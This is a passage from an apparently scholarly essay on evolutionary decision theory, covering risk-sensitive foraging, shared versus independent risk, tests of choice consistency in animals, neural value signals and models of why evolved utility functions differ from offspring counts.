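The best action always has a canonical cost of zero. For the bird with reserves of 2 and one choice left, the sure meal has a canonical cost of 0.5, because a bird that takes it gives up a 50% chance of survival. With two choices left, gambling first has a canonical cost of only 0.25, since a bird that loses can gamble again.

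These losses add up correctly. Suppose the bird gambles first and, if the gamble fails, takes the sure meal. The first mistake loses 0.25. Half the time the bird then makes the second mistake, which loses 0.5, so the expected total is 0.5, which matches the drop in its chance of survival under this plan from 100 to 50 per cent.

The canonical cost doesn't let us infer any more from behaviour. We can calculate it only if we already know how the animal's state affects its future reproduction, and an animal that always did the best thing would show us only which actions have a canonical cost of zero. We might learn more from an animal that makes mistakes. In some of their later models, McNamara and Houston assume that animals make an error less often when its canonical cost is higher. If so, the frequency of each mistake gives some indication of its canonical cost.

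### Do hungry animals gamble?

The bird before dusk gives a prediction that we can test. In 1981 David Stephens worked it out for a bird that chooses one way of feeding and keeps to it all day. Let *x*₀ be its reserves at dawn, *x\** the reserves it needs at dusk and *T* the length of the day. If an option supplies food at an average rate γ with standard deviation σ, the bird's chance of surviving is highest when

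$$\frac{x_0+\gamma T-x^*}{\sigma}$$

is as large as possible. When two options have the same average, a bird that expects to have enough should choose the steadier one. A bird that expects to fall short should choose the more variable one, because only unusual luck can save it.

A bird that can switch between options during the day does better still. Suppose it expects to have exactly enough reserves at dusk, and one option is three times as variable as the other. In Stephens's model, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if it sticks to one option. Its chance rises to 75 per cent if it can switch freely, choosing the more variable option whenever it is behind and the less variable one whenever it is ahead.

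Thomas Caraco had already begun testing juncos, which are small North American sparrows. In one study he ran 84 experiments on four dark-eyed juncos, each in a separate aviary with two feeding stations. One station always gave the same number of seeds, and the other gave a varying number with the same average. The juncos preferred the constant station when they were getting more food than they needed to replace the energy they used, and the variable one when they were getting less. The theory predicts this, but four birds is a very small sample.

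McNamara and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop the theory, later accepted that the data do not support its predictions of risk-taking, citing a 1996 review by Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson. In the experiments reviewed, animals usually avoided variation in the amount of food or were indifferent to it, but usually preferred variation in the delay before food arrived. The animal's energy budget doesn't explain that difference.

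McNamara and colleagues suggest that the animal and the experimenter may see the experiment differently. The experimenter knows that no hawk will come, the weather won't change and the two options will stay as they are. The animal can't know this, and its behaviour evolved in places where none of it was true. This is quite plausible, but it makes the theory less predictive, because researchers could explain almost any result by appealing to an unknown past environment. To test the suggestion, they would have to say beforehand which natural conditions the behaviour suits.

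The theory's predictions about danger have also not always held. An animal with more energy should usually accept less risk from predators, as the well-fed bird did when it chose the sheltered patch, but in one experiment gray jays, which store food, tended to do the opposite. Reproductive value may therefore be the right measure of what selection favours even if real animals follow it only roughly. The results so far give little reason to think that hungry animals reliably gamble when they should.

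### When everyone shares the same luck

So far we have assumed that each animal faces its own independent risks, as when an owl catches one vole and leaves the others unharmed. Under that assumption, selection favours the highest expected number of offspring. But a drought affects the whole population at once. In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) showed that selection under such shared risks can favour choices that violate expected utility theory.

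Suppose each animal in a lineage breeds once, leaving either 1 or 4 offspring with equal probability, and then dies. If the lineage is large and the animals' luck is independent, about half of them leave 4 offspring in every generation, so the lineage grows about 2.5-fold per generation. If the animals in a generation all have the same luck, the lineage quadruples in good generations and stays the same size in bad ones. Over ten generations, five good and five bad, it grows 4⁵-fold, or 1,024-fold, the same as if it had doubled every generation. With independent luck, it grows about 9,500-fold over the same period.

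A third type always leaves 2.2 offspring, averaged over many animals. It grows more slowly than the lineage with independent luck and faster than the one with shared luck. Selection therefore favours the gamble over a certain 2.2 when the risk is independent, and the reverse when it is shared. Each animal faces the same gamble in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on an animal's own number of offspring can fit both choices.

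For independent risks, the utility function is the number of offspring. For shared risks, it is the logarithm of that number, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. The logarithm correctly treats zero offspring as infinitely bad. If the bad outcome is 0 offspring instead of 1, a lineage with independent risks still doubles every generation, but one with shared risks dies out in the first bad year. The average size of the lineage with shared risks, taken across all possible histories, also doubles every generation, but after ten years that average comes entirely from the one history in 1,024 without a bad year.

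Selection can even favour an option that is worse for each individual. Suppose each member of one type has an independent, even chance of 1 or 3.5 offspring, while all members of another type share the outcome of a single even gamble between 1 and 4. The second gamble is better for a single animal, but the first type takes over because it grows 2.25-fold per generation, while the second grows only 2-fold on average over many generations.

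A lineage may also do best by mixing strategies. If about 30 per cent of its members take the shared gamble over 1 or 4 and the rest take the certain 2.2, it grows about 2.25-fold per generation, faster than if all its members made the same choice. Under an expected utility function, a mixture can't be better than both of its ingredients, as we saw with the vole that preferred to divide its time between nest and meadow. Plants may do something similar when some of their seeds germinate right away and others wait, so that a single bad season can't kill them all.

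We can recover a utility function for individuals, and it resembles Grafen's. McNamara and colleagues show that in the best possible lineage, each member maximises the expected ratio of its own number of offspring to the lineage's average in the same conditions. In our example, the average at the best mixture is 2.75 in good years and about 1.83 in bad ones. The shared gamble then scores (4/2.75 + 1/1.83)/2 = 1, and so does the certain 2.2, so neither type of animal would do better by switching. An independent gamble between 1 and 4 offspring scores 1.14, so the function correctly ranks it higher.

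As with the overheated lizard, describing the outcome more fully removes the inconsistency. Here the description has to include how many offspring the other animals left, so the utility of leaving 4 offspring depends on how the others did. Robson's result therefore rules out a utility function for an animal that cares only about its own success, but allows one for an animal that also takes account of the others.

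### Pessimism about probabilities

In *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, Price and Jones (2020) propose that evolution handled the problem by distorting probabilities. They start with herders in northern Kenya, many of whom keep both goats and camels even though goat herds grow three times as fast. A household with a mixed herd, mostly of camels, has a nearly 70 per cent chance of lasting in the long term, compared with 0.4 per cent for one that keeps only goats. A drought affects all of a household's goats together, and good years later can't make up for losing the whole herd.

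Price and Jones suppose that an animal or person can judge average survival or fertility but can't calculate long-term growth. An agent that maximised the average would overvalue options with variable outcomes. It could correct this by giving the better outcomes less weight than their actual probabilities, which economists call pessimistic weighting. For an even chance of 1 or 4 offspring, treating the probability of the good outcome as one-third gives 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, which matches the lineage's long-term growth per generation when all its members get the same outcome each time.

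This may help explain some well-known violations of independence in human choices, because economists already use pessimistic weighting to describe them. But no single weighting rule is right for every gamble. For a shared even chance of 1 or 2 offspring, growth is about 1.41-fold, so the good outcome would need a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.33. Price and Jones accept that the best weighting depends on the gambles an organism faces. Independent risks also give no reason for pessimism. An animal that valued an independent gamble over 1 or 4 at only 2 would choose the certain 2.2, and its lineage would grow more slowly than one that took the gamble. The explanation therefore needs evidence that the important risks in our past were mostly shared, or that people are more pessimistic about shared risks than about private ones.

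### Does shared risk always matter?

Robson's result depends partly on his example having separate generations. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes use a model in which animals are born and die continuously. If conditions change everyone's birth or death rate together, and the rates don't depend on age, the population's long-run growth rate is the average of its growth rates in the different conditions. Growth is the same when these rates vary independently for each animal, so selection doesn't favour different attitudes to shared and independent risks.

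The two results are consistent because they compare the same shared gamble with different safe alternatives, as Robson and Samuelson (2019) point out in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*. A population that grows 4-fold in a good year and stays constant in a bad one has continuous growth rates of ln 4, or 1.39, and 0. The average rate is 0.69, which is equivalent to doubling every year. The shared gamble therefore does as well as steady doubling but much worse than steady 2.5-fold growth.

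Robatto and Szentes treat sudden disasters separately. Suppose a storm comes once every ten years on average and kills half the population. This lowers the growth rate by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.069 a year. If each animal instead had an independent 5 per cent risk of death per year, the growth rate would fall by only 0.05. So even in continuous time, shared disasters reduce growth more than independent risks with the same average death rate.

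The difference also returns when age is taken into account. Robson and Samuelson show that if animals can't breed until they reach a certain age, shared variation in adult fertility slows long-run growth, because the delay before breeding acts much like the gap between generations. If every animal breeds at one particular age, the continuous model gives essentially Robson's original result. But when shared changes are rare, variation in fertility can, under some conditions, speed up growth if it occurs at young ages and slow it if it occurs at old ages, and shared variation in mortality can speed up growth at any age. Selection might therefore favour avoiding a shared risk in one species or age group and seeking it in another.

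Robson and Robalino think that only evidence about behaviour can show which model is closest to reality, and they describe experiments that Robalino ran with Ryan Oprea. Each participant chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, and earned money for each one. A laser then fired at a random height, and if it hit the stack, the participant got nothing. Stacking 25 boxes would maximise average winnings, but people who played alone stacked 19.5 on average.

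Participants also played one of three social versions. In the first, their choice also set the height of 30 other people's stacks, and one laser decided the result for everybody. The chance of winning was the same as when they played alone, but people took significantly less risk. This might have been because they didn't want to gamble with other people's money. In the second version, the others had already chosen their own stacks and faced the same laser as the participant. People were again more cautious than when they played alone, even though their choice didn't affect anyone else. In the third, the participant's stack hung from the ceiling, so they tended to win when the others lost. They took slightly more risk than when they played alone, but the difference wasn't significant.

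These results count against the idea that people care only about their own probabilities of winning, and they fit Robson's prediction. They don't show that natural selection produced the preference. Someone who liked to come out ahead of others would value a win more when the others lost, and so would also be more cautious when everyone faced the same laser. This rivalry might have evolved, since evolutionary success under shared risk depends on relative numbers of offspring, but people could also have learned it. Age offers a more specific test, because Robson and Samuelson's model predicts that people seek shared risks to their income when they are young and avoid them more as they get older.

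## Do animals choose as a utility function requires?

Experimenters can test whether an animal's choices fit a utility function without knowing how those choices affect its reproductive value. They offer it the same options in different combinations and see whether its preferences stay the same. They mostly use three tests, and each failure rules out a different kind of utility function.

### Three tests of consistency

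The most basic test is transitivity, which means that an animal's choices don't form a cycle like the one with the lizard's ledges. If the choices reliably form a cycle, no utility function can describe them, not even one that only ranks the options.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means adding an option should not change the preference between two others. Because animals rarely choose the same thing every time, experimenters often use a strict version called the constant-ratio rule. If an animal chooses A twice as often as B when it has only those two options, it should still do so when C is also available. This would hold if each option had a fixed value and the animal chose options in proportion to their values.

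Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires only that adding an option does not make an animal choose an existing one more often. Suppose a bird picks seeds on half its visits and berries on the other half. If we add a second, identical dish of seeds, it may still pick berries half the time and split its other visits between the two dishes. It now picks the first dish only half as often as the berries, which breaks the constant-ratio rule, but it doesn't pick either of the original options more often than before. A utility function whose values vary from visit to visit can explain this pattern, but it can't explain a rise in an existing option's share, because on each visit the animal would choose either the new option or whatever it would have chosen without it.

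Independence of irrelevant alternatives is easy to confuse with von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The axiom concerns mixing each of two lotteries with a third by chance, whereas this test offers a third option alongside the other two. The animal with the 5 per cent risk budget broke the axiom, but it would pass all three tests here because it always takes the allowed option with the most food. An animal can therefore choose consistently among the options it is offered without having an expected utility function.

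### Flies and worms

Male fruit flies' choices of mate are mostly transitive. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave males a choice between females from two of ten inbred lines, and tested all 45 pairs of lines. Females within a line are genetically identical, so they could offer many males the same choice. The choices were transitive in 95 per cent of the sets of three lines, while random choices would be transitive in 75 per cent. A repeat of the experiment gave the same figure, and males of an unrelated strain reached 99 per cent. Males also chose consistently in the dark, as did mutants that couldn't detect some of the females' chemical signals. In the dark, these mutants hardly mated at all.

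Each male chose only once, however, so the ranking describes the population, and the experiment couldn't test whether individual males choose consistently. The females influenced the ranking too, because males mated more with the lines that accepted them quickly. When the researchers corrected for this statistically, the figure fell to 88 per cent. They also tested males with decapitated females, which couldn't respond, and males tended to stay closer to the usual favourite in four of the five pairs tested.

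The evidence that this ranking is adaptive is weaker. Males' choices matched the number of offspring only when the researchers left out one line, whose females produced many young but attracted few males. After the researchers corrected for the females' willingness to mate, the choices had no relation to offspring number. The flies as a group probably rank mates, but we can't conclude that they rank them by fitness.

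Nematode worms are mostly consistent too, with some exceptions. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with different smells or salts near the edge, and counted how many went to each. In more than 85 per cent of the 378 pairs of options tested, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more strongly on its own. Their preferences formed a cycle in only 3 per cent of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that gave clear enough results.

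One of these cycles held up well when the researchers repeated the test. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. But a group can produce a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. If a third of the members rank three options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them now chose diacetyl, so they weren't a minority with a different ranking.

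The worms also failed the other two tests. When they could choose only between isoamyl alcohol and diacetyl, about twice as many went to isoamyl alcohol. When the researchers added trimethylthiazole, about 10 per cent of the worms went to it, and about twice as many of the rest chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol. Diacetyl's share rose from about a third to more than half, so even a utility function whose values for the three odours vary can't explain the result.

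The cycle seems to come from the worms' sense of smell. Diacetyl and trimethylthiazole act on the same pair of sensory neurons through different receptors. With enough diacetyl in the background, trimethylthiazole repels worms instead of attracting them, but a background of trimethylthiazole doesn't change their attraction to diacetyl. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor were still attracted to trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was present. A utility function could still describe the worms' choices if an odour counted as a different option whenever another was present, since it may smell different then. The function would then need a separate value for every combination of odours.

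### When the experiment changes the animal

Differences in hunger can explain some apparently irrational choices. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) point out in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that an experimenter can describe the options to a person but has to let an animal try them. If the options are food, trying them affects how hungry the animal is.

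Researchers trained starlings to peck coloured keys. One key gave 5 units of food after 10 seconds, and another gave 2 units after 4 seconds. A third key, the decoy, gave half as much food per second of delay. It had two versions, one giving 5 units after 20 seconds and the other 1 unit after 4 seconds. The birds then waited a minute before the next trial, so the 5-unit decoy supplied about four times as much food per hour as the 1-unit decoy.

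Six starlings trained with both decoys in turn tended to choose the larger, later meal more often when they had the poorer decoy. Compared across the two treatments, their choices violated both regularity and the constant-ratio rule. But the birds had also eaten less with the poorer decoy. Six others got extra food so that they ate the same amount in both treatments, and their preferences did not detectably change. Ten more birds never saw a decoy but got free food in the amounts the decoys would have supplied. They too preferred the larger meal more strongly when they got less food.

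Groups of six are too small to rule out a slight effect of the decoy itself, but the free food produced the shift without any decoy. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspect that hunger also explains an earlier result with grey jays. Jays that had collected about 25 raisins were more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins than jays that had collected about 62. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that differences in hunger explain every inconsistency. Such differences can't easily explain the worms' choices, since all the worms had gone without food for about the same time.

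Hunger may also make an animal's choices more consistent. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys were more consistent when they were hungry, and one monkey, Ada, sometimes chose between foods in a cycle when she was full. This fits McNamara and Houston's assumption that animals make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it, because a full monkey loses little by taking the wrong food.

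The time between choices can matter as well as hunger. D’Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, gave 12 capuchins 960 trials each. In the main test, each monkey chose between a piece of a favourite food and the same piece plus some food it liked less. As a group, the monkeys preferred both foods together. But when they liked the extra food much less than the favourite, 8 of the 12 showed no clear preference with 10 seconds between trials, and 5 showed none with 30 seconds. When they liked the extra food nearly as much as the favourite, only 1 monkey showed no clear preference with the 10-second gap, and all 12 showed one with the 30-second gap.

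The monkeys nearly always ate the less popular food when it was offered alone, so it had some value to them. But eating it may delay the next chance to get their favourite food, which would explain why the gap between trials mattered. The experiment tests whether extra food adds value, not whether preferences are transitive or independent of other options. A monkey that gives the extra food no value in this situation can still have a utility function. Each monkey had only about 60 main trials in each condition, so some monkeys that showed no clear preference may have had a weak one.

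### Food from hard times

*Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (Halpern and Seeman, 2016) describes an experiment in which starlings learned about one food source while hungry and another while well fed. The birds later preferred the source that had fed them when they were hungry, even when it took longer to deliver food. Their hunger at the time of the choice can't explain this preference. Fish and desert locusts behave similarly. Biologists call this state-dependent valuation, because the animal seems to remember how much the food was worth to it when it learned about the source. A utility function can rank the slower source higher, but it's hard to see why that ranking would help the bird.

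In 2012 McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston proposed that such a bias could be adaptive for an animal that doesn't know how good its surroundings are. In their model, an animal has to survive a winter of 500 steps. It can store up to 10 units of energy, uses 1 unit per step and finds 0, 1 or 2. Conditions switch at random between good and sparse, and the animal can't observe which they are. On half the steps, it can choose between a risky option, which is better in good conditions, and a safe one, which is better in sparse conditions.

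The animal keeps a running average of what each option has been worth, but gives food more weight when its reserves are low. A unit of food found when it has 1 unit in reserve counts about five times as much as one found when it has 9. Animals following this rule survive the winter just under 80 per cent of the time.

Halpern and Seeman simulated 100,000 winters to compare this state-dependent rule with simpler ones. Animals that took the safe option whenever they could survived almost 91 per cent of the time, about as often as animals that always knew the conditions. Animals that switched to the risky option after it yielded 2 units, and back to the safe one after the risky one yielded nothing, survived more than 85 per cent of the time. When Halpern and Seeman made food harder to find and gave the animals more choices, always taking the safe option worked 70 per cent of the time, the switching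 rule 74 per cent, and the state-dependent rule only about 5 per cent.

If natural conditions were like those in the model, selection should therefore have favoured one of the simpler rules. Halpern and Seeman suggest that limits on memory and computation may explain some apparently irrational behaviour in animals, and that animals may combine several rules. But they accept that their switching rule doesn't produce the starlings' bias, so their result counts against one evolutionary explanation without replacing it. Kacelnik told them that the bias is short-lived, and that animals start to switch to the better source once they have experienced both in the same state.

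### A cycle that pays

An animal can also violate transitivity because it is choosing as well as possible. Suppose a bird finds some prey in the evening, and nothing else will turn up before dark. Any prey it doesn't take immediately will eventually escape.

| Prey | Energy | Time to eat | Escapes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 units | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| B | 2 units | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
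| C | 5 units | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

If the bird finds A and B, it should start with A. B will still be there four minutes later, so the bird gets 6 units, whereas A would escape while the bird was eating B. If it finds B and C, it should start with B, because it can then eat C as well and get 7 units. If it finds A and C, whichever it leaves will escape, so it should take C, which has more energy. The bird prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it gets as much energy as possible every time.

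If the bird finds all three, it should eat B and then C, for 7 units. Adding C changes its first choice from A to B, so the bird also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and regularity.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal can violate transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives while maximising its rate of food gain. This can happen because an option available now may soon disappear, or a better one may soon return. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that the options available now must be a guide to those available soon, and that they can't all take the same time to handle. The result doesn't require the animal's own state to change.

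Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, had already found another way that maximising fitness can produce circular preferences, in which the animal can fall back on an option it didn't choose if it has bad luck later. For example, a bird might try an unreliable feeding patch only when there is a dependable one nearby. These models show that fitness maximisers can have circular preferences, but not that any particular animal has them for these reasons.

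### The cost of redescribing the options

Our bird has a utility function over whole evenings, not single prey. Eating B and then C scores 7, A and then B scores 6, C alone scores 5, A alone scores 4 and B alone scores 2. The bird always chooses the available evening with the highest score. The starlings' preferences also become consistent if we include their energy reserves in the outcome, as we did with the overheated lizard's temperature.

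Adding hunger, expectations or a mixture of smells to the outcome makes the theory harder to test. If we do this whenever a preference reverses, the triviality argument applies again. An observer can avoid this by using the new description of the outcome to predict something else. In our explanation, the bird's cycle depends on the other prey staying for a while. If an experimenter always removed whatever the bird didn't choose, and the bird learned this, it should prefer C to A, A to B and C to B. If the cycle continued, either the explanation would be wrong or the bird would be following a fixed rule that had worked in the wild.

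Schuck-Paim and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they equalised the starlings' food. *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* describes another. Well-fed lizards chose a constant food supply 9.9 times on average and a variable one 7.3 times, while lizards that hadn't eaten for 48 hours chose the constant supply 7.5 times and the variable one 10 times. These preferences are consistent if hunger is included in the outcome, and the theory of the bird before dusk had predicted the direction of the change decades earlier. That prediction could well have been wrong, since other species have often failed to behave this way.

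Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found that starlings gave up food for information they couldn't use. The birds strongly preferred an option with a lower chance of food if a signal straight after the choice showed whether food was coming. In the wild, though, a predator that learns early that its prey has escaped can save time by looking for something else. Learning this just before the end of the chase would not save time. The starlings' behaviour fits this explanation, because they did not show the strong preference when the signal came just before the outcome.

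### A scale for the theorist and a scale for the animal

Even if an animal's choices passed every test, its brain might not contain a scale of value. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, distinguishes two things scientists mean by a common currency. An ultimate currency is a measure that a theorist uses to describe the pattern in an animal's behaviour, such as reproductive value or the utility that economists infer from choices. A proximal currency is inside the animal and helps determine its choices.

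Spurrett illustrates the difference with a giant sea slug that eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but doesn't eat its own eggs while it is laying them. Laying eggs releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. A biologist can explain the benefit of this restraint in terms of reproductive value, but the slug doesn't compare the value of a meal with the value of its young. Similarly, the order in the male fruit flies' choices can't all have come from a scale in their brains, because some of it came from the females' willingness to mate.

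Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover made a more plausible inference from behaviour to the brain. They let rats choose between things to taste and electrical stimulation of the brain, and found that the rats valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. They concluded that the brain must represent both rewards on a single scale. This is better evidence than a consistent ranking, because the rats combined two very different rewards. It is still an inference from behaviour, and Spurrett notes that other researchers dispute such inferences.

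### Looking for value in the brain

Robson and Robalino rely on more direct evidence, including the match between monkeys' dopamine activity and the utility curves inferred from their choices. But juice was the only reward in that experiment, and a common scale would also have to cover things like safety and effort. Robson and Robalino also cite a survey that found similar brain circuits at work in pleasures as different as food and music, though shared circuits need not measure all rewards in the same units.

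Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally uses such a scale to choose, though they accept that it can work out how much something is worth when it has to. The orbitofrontal cortex is a region just above the eyes where many neurons respond more strongly to better rewards. In a 1999 experiment, however, neurons there responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that this signal reflects a comparison the brain has already made, so it can't be the value that went into the comparison.

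They also point out that most neurons in this region show no relation to value, and some respond less to better rewards. If the neurons instead signaled which option was present, some would still seem to track value by chance, because most experiments use only a few options. Better rewards also attract more attention and produce more vigorous movements, which could explain some of the activity. However, some experiments have found signals that depend less on the alternatives.

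Robson and Robalino's work suggests why a utility signal might depend on context. Because of neural noise, the brain can distinguish only a limited number of levels of value. Suppose it can tell only whether each of two options is above or below a single threshold, and guesses when both are on the same side. It makes the fewest mistakes, 25 per cent, when the threshold is at the median of the options it usually meets. With nine thresholds that divide those options into ten equally likely groups, the error rate falls to 5 per cent. If the available food improves, the thresholds should move up. Hayden and Niv recognise that neurons might adjust their range like this, but they think it is simpler to suppose that neurons encode relative preference.

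A movable scale should cause few problems when an animal evaluates two options together, but it could mislead an animal that compares values it learned in different circumstances. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment in which people learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. When they later chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the losing one. The starlings that preferred the food source from hard times made a similar mistake.

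Hayden and Niv's explanation is that people and animals often learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that repeats whatever turns out better than expected may end up always pressing the third lever. It would get as much juice as possible without having learned that the second lever is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

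This kind of learning still requires the animal to judge whether a result was better than expected. If results can include food, water and pain, the animal seems to need a common measure of reward to make that judgment. Hayden and Niv accept that models of this kind assume such a measure, though it need not be as consistent as economists require. Their argument is therefore stronger against the claim that the brain assigns a value to each option before choosing than against the claim that it has any common measure of reward.

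In 2021, Hayden and Niv proposed a test based on addition. If neurons encode value on a common scale, an offer that combines two 0.05 ml juice rewards should produce the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never seen the combination before. Shizgal and Conover had found something similar in rats' choices, but Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried the test with neurons.

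## Why organisms want food and warmth, not only offspring

A starling choosing between two feeding options compares the food and the delay, not how many young each option would lead to. Yet selection favours animals that leave more descendants, however well they eat. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why evolution didn't produce individuals who care only about offspring and treat food as a means to having them, as most people treat money as a means to other things. People want many things for their own sake, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham listed 26 kinds of simple pleasure and pain.

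### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson and Robalino answer with a small example. Option A gives an individual 1 offspring with probability 1/3 and 2 offspring with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B reverses the probabilities and averages 4/3. An individual that doesn't know this tries each option once and commits to whichever gave more offspring, choosing at random if they tied. A wins the trial with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. From then on it averages

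$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{5}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{4}{3}=\tfrac{14}{9}\approx 1.56.$$

An individual born with a preference for A gets about 1.67. Its lineage grows about 7 per cent faster per generation than that of an individual that has to experiment, enough to double its relative size in ten generations. More trials would improve the experimenter's choices, but slowly. After ten trials of each option it would still choose wrongly about 6 per cent of the time, and few animals could breed twenty times to learn which option is better.

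The inborn preference for A does better than trying both only if A is the better option in more than two-thirds of the places. An individual that tries both averages 14/9 wherever it is born, while one that always picks A gets 5/3 where A is better and 4/3 where B is better.

Animals eat far more often than they breed, so they can learn about food much faster. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) studies a bandit problem, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like slot machines. If the individual's utility reflects the offspring it can expect from each payoff, it can adapt quickly to any set of payoff probabilities with a simple rule. It alternates between two options, keeps a running total of the difference in utility, and commits to the option with the higher total once the difference is large enough.

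Suppose the payoffs of A and B are units of food instead of offspring, and the animal commits when one option is 3 units ahead. It then picks the better option 98 per cent of the time, after trying each about nine times on average. Eating nine meals from each of two patches might take a day or two, but raising eighteen broods would take longer than most animals live. The animal can learn from meals only because it inherits a liking for food, which takes the place of knowing that food leads to offspring, something it could never have discovered for itself.

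Robson also proved the converse result that any rule doing as well as possible for every set of probabilities must imply this utility function. This result is about choices, so it supports describing the animal as if it maximizes the function, but leaves open how the animal chooses.

### Inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson describe the evolution of utility functions as a principal–agent problem. In the economic version, the owner of a firm (the principal) designs a contract for a manager (the agent) who knows more about the daily running of the business. In the biological version, natural selection replaces the owner and a utility function replaces the contract. The comparison is a metaphor for trial and error, in which individuals with better utility functions leave more offspring.

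Suppose a bird needs equal amounts of seeds and insects to breed well, and can find 6 seeds or 4 insects an hour. It should spend 40 per cent of its time on seeds, which gives it 2.4 of each per hour. If it can find only 2 seeds an hour the next month, it should spend two-thirds of its time on them. An inherited timetable couldn't keep up with such changes, and no bird breeds often enough to discover by trial that a balanced diet matters. But a bird that likes a balanced diet and learns where the food is can adjust its time to keep its diet balanced.

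Rayo and Robson's theorem makes this more precise. An individual takes an action *x*, and its fitness *y*, the number of its offspring adjusted for their quality, depends on *x* and on an unknown state of the world, σ. Past generations have supplied inherited information *s* about σ, and the individual has local information *t*. Under the assumptions below, the individual will choose the best action for every combination of *s* and *t* if its utility function is

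$$U = y+\alpha(x,s).$$

The term α rewards or penalises the action itself, whatever offspring result, by an amount that depends on the inherited information.

For example, let *x* be the fat a vole stores for winter and σ the best amount, and suppose its fitness falls with the square of the difference. Inherited information points to 10 grams, while the vole's own impressions of the autumn point to 6. If the inherited information is three times as precise, the best estimate gives it three times the weight, which comes to 9 grams. A vole that cared only about offspring would store 6, because its own impressions are all it can reason from. The utility function

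$$U=-(x-\sigma)^2-3(x-10)^2$$

makes it store 9. The vole need not know that its ancestors did well with 10 grams. It only has to dislike being much lighter or heavier than that.

If the vole's own information were perfect, the second term would disappear and offspring alone would be the right utility. If its information were worthless, only the second term would matter. In between, caring only about offspring is right only when the inherited and local information happen to indicate the same amount. Rayo and Robson prove that, in general, for given local information, offspring alone can be right for at most one value of the inherited information. The split into two terms isn't unique, though. Since *y* depends on *x* and σ, we could write the same utility function without mentioning offspring.

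The theorem assumes that:

- the individual doesn't know the inherited information as a fact, and its utility function doesn't change with its local information;
- it draws the right conclusions from its local information and maximises expected utility;
- higher values of either kind of information make higher states more likely;
- each action has diminishing returns, a higher state raises the return to every action, and doing more of one action never lowers the return to another.

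The explanation depends mostly on the first assumption. An individual that knew everything its ancestors' experience implied could maximise offspring directly. If its utility could depend on all its local information, a function that assigned 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest would also work, but that is the function from the triviality argument. Rayo and Robson accept that utility responds to some local conditions, as when a cold person enjoys a hot drink, and treat the assumption as an approximation.

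The last assumption rules out some ordinary cases, such as two foods that can replace each other, because eating more of one makes the other less useful. Without that assumption, the conclusion that offspring alone is usually not enough probably still holds, but the simple sum might not.

The theorem also applies to fear. Hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many. Rayo and Robson suggest that inherited information about large carnivores is precise, whereas the risks and benefits of crossing a river depend on local conditions. But a single meeting with a bear is also more dangerous than a single river crossing, which could explain the difference in worry without the theorem.

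Experiments show that monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes but quickly learn it from watching a frightened monkey. Teaching them to fear flowers in the same way is much harder. In the model, an animal with precise inherited information changes its behaviour only on strong local evidence, so an onlooker can learn more from any change. The onlooker should match two-thirds of a change in its companion's behaviour if the inherited and local information are equally precise, and four-fifths if the inherited information is three times as precise. The model fits these results only loosely, because precise inherited information about snakes should have produced an inborn fear of them.

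### The steak on the grill

Rayo and Robson's individual reasons correctly from what it knows, but the individuals in Samuelson and Swinkels's *Information, evolution and utility* (2006) make mistakes. An agent must decide whether to accept an option, such as food, and estimates how much accepting would change its chance of surviving to reproduce. It must apply the same rough rule to every situation, although some of its information is better than the rest. Surviving has a utility of 1, and eating has a separate utility, *y*.

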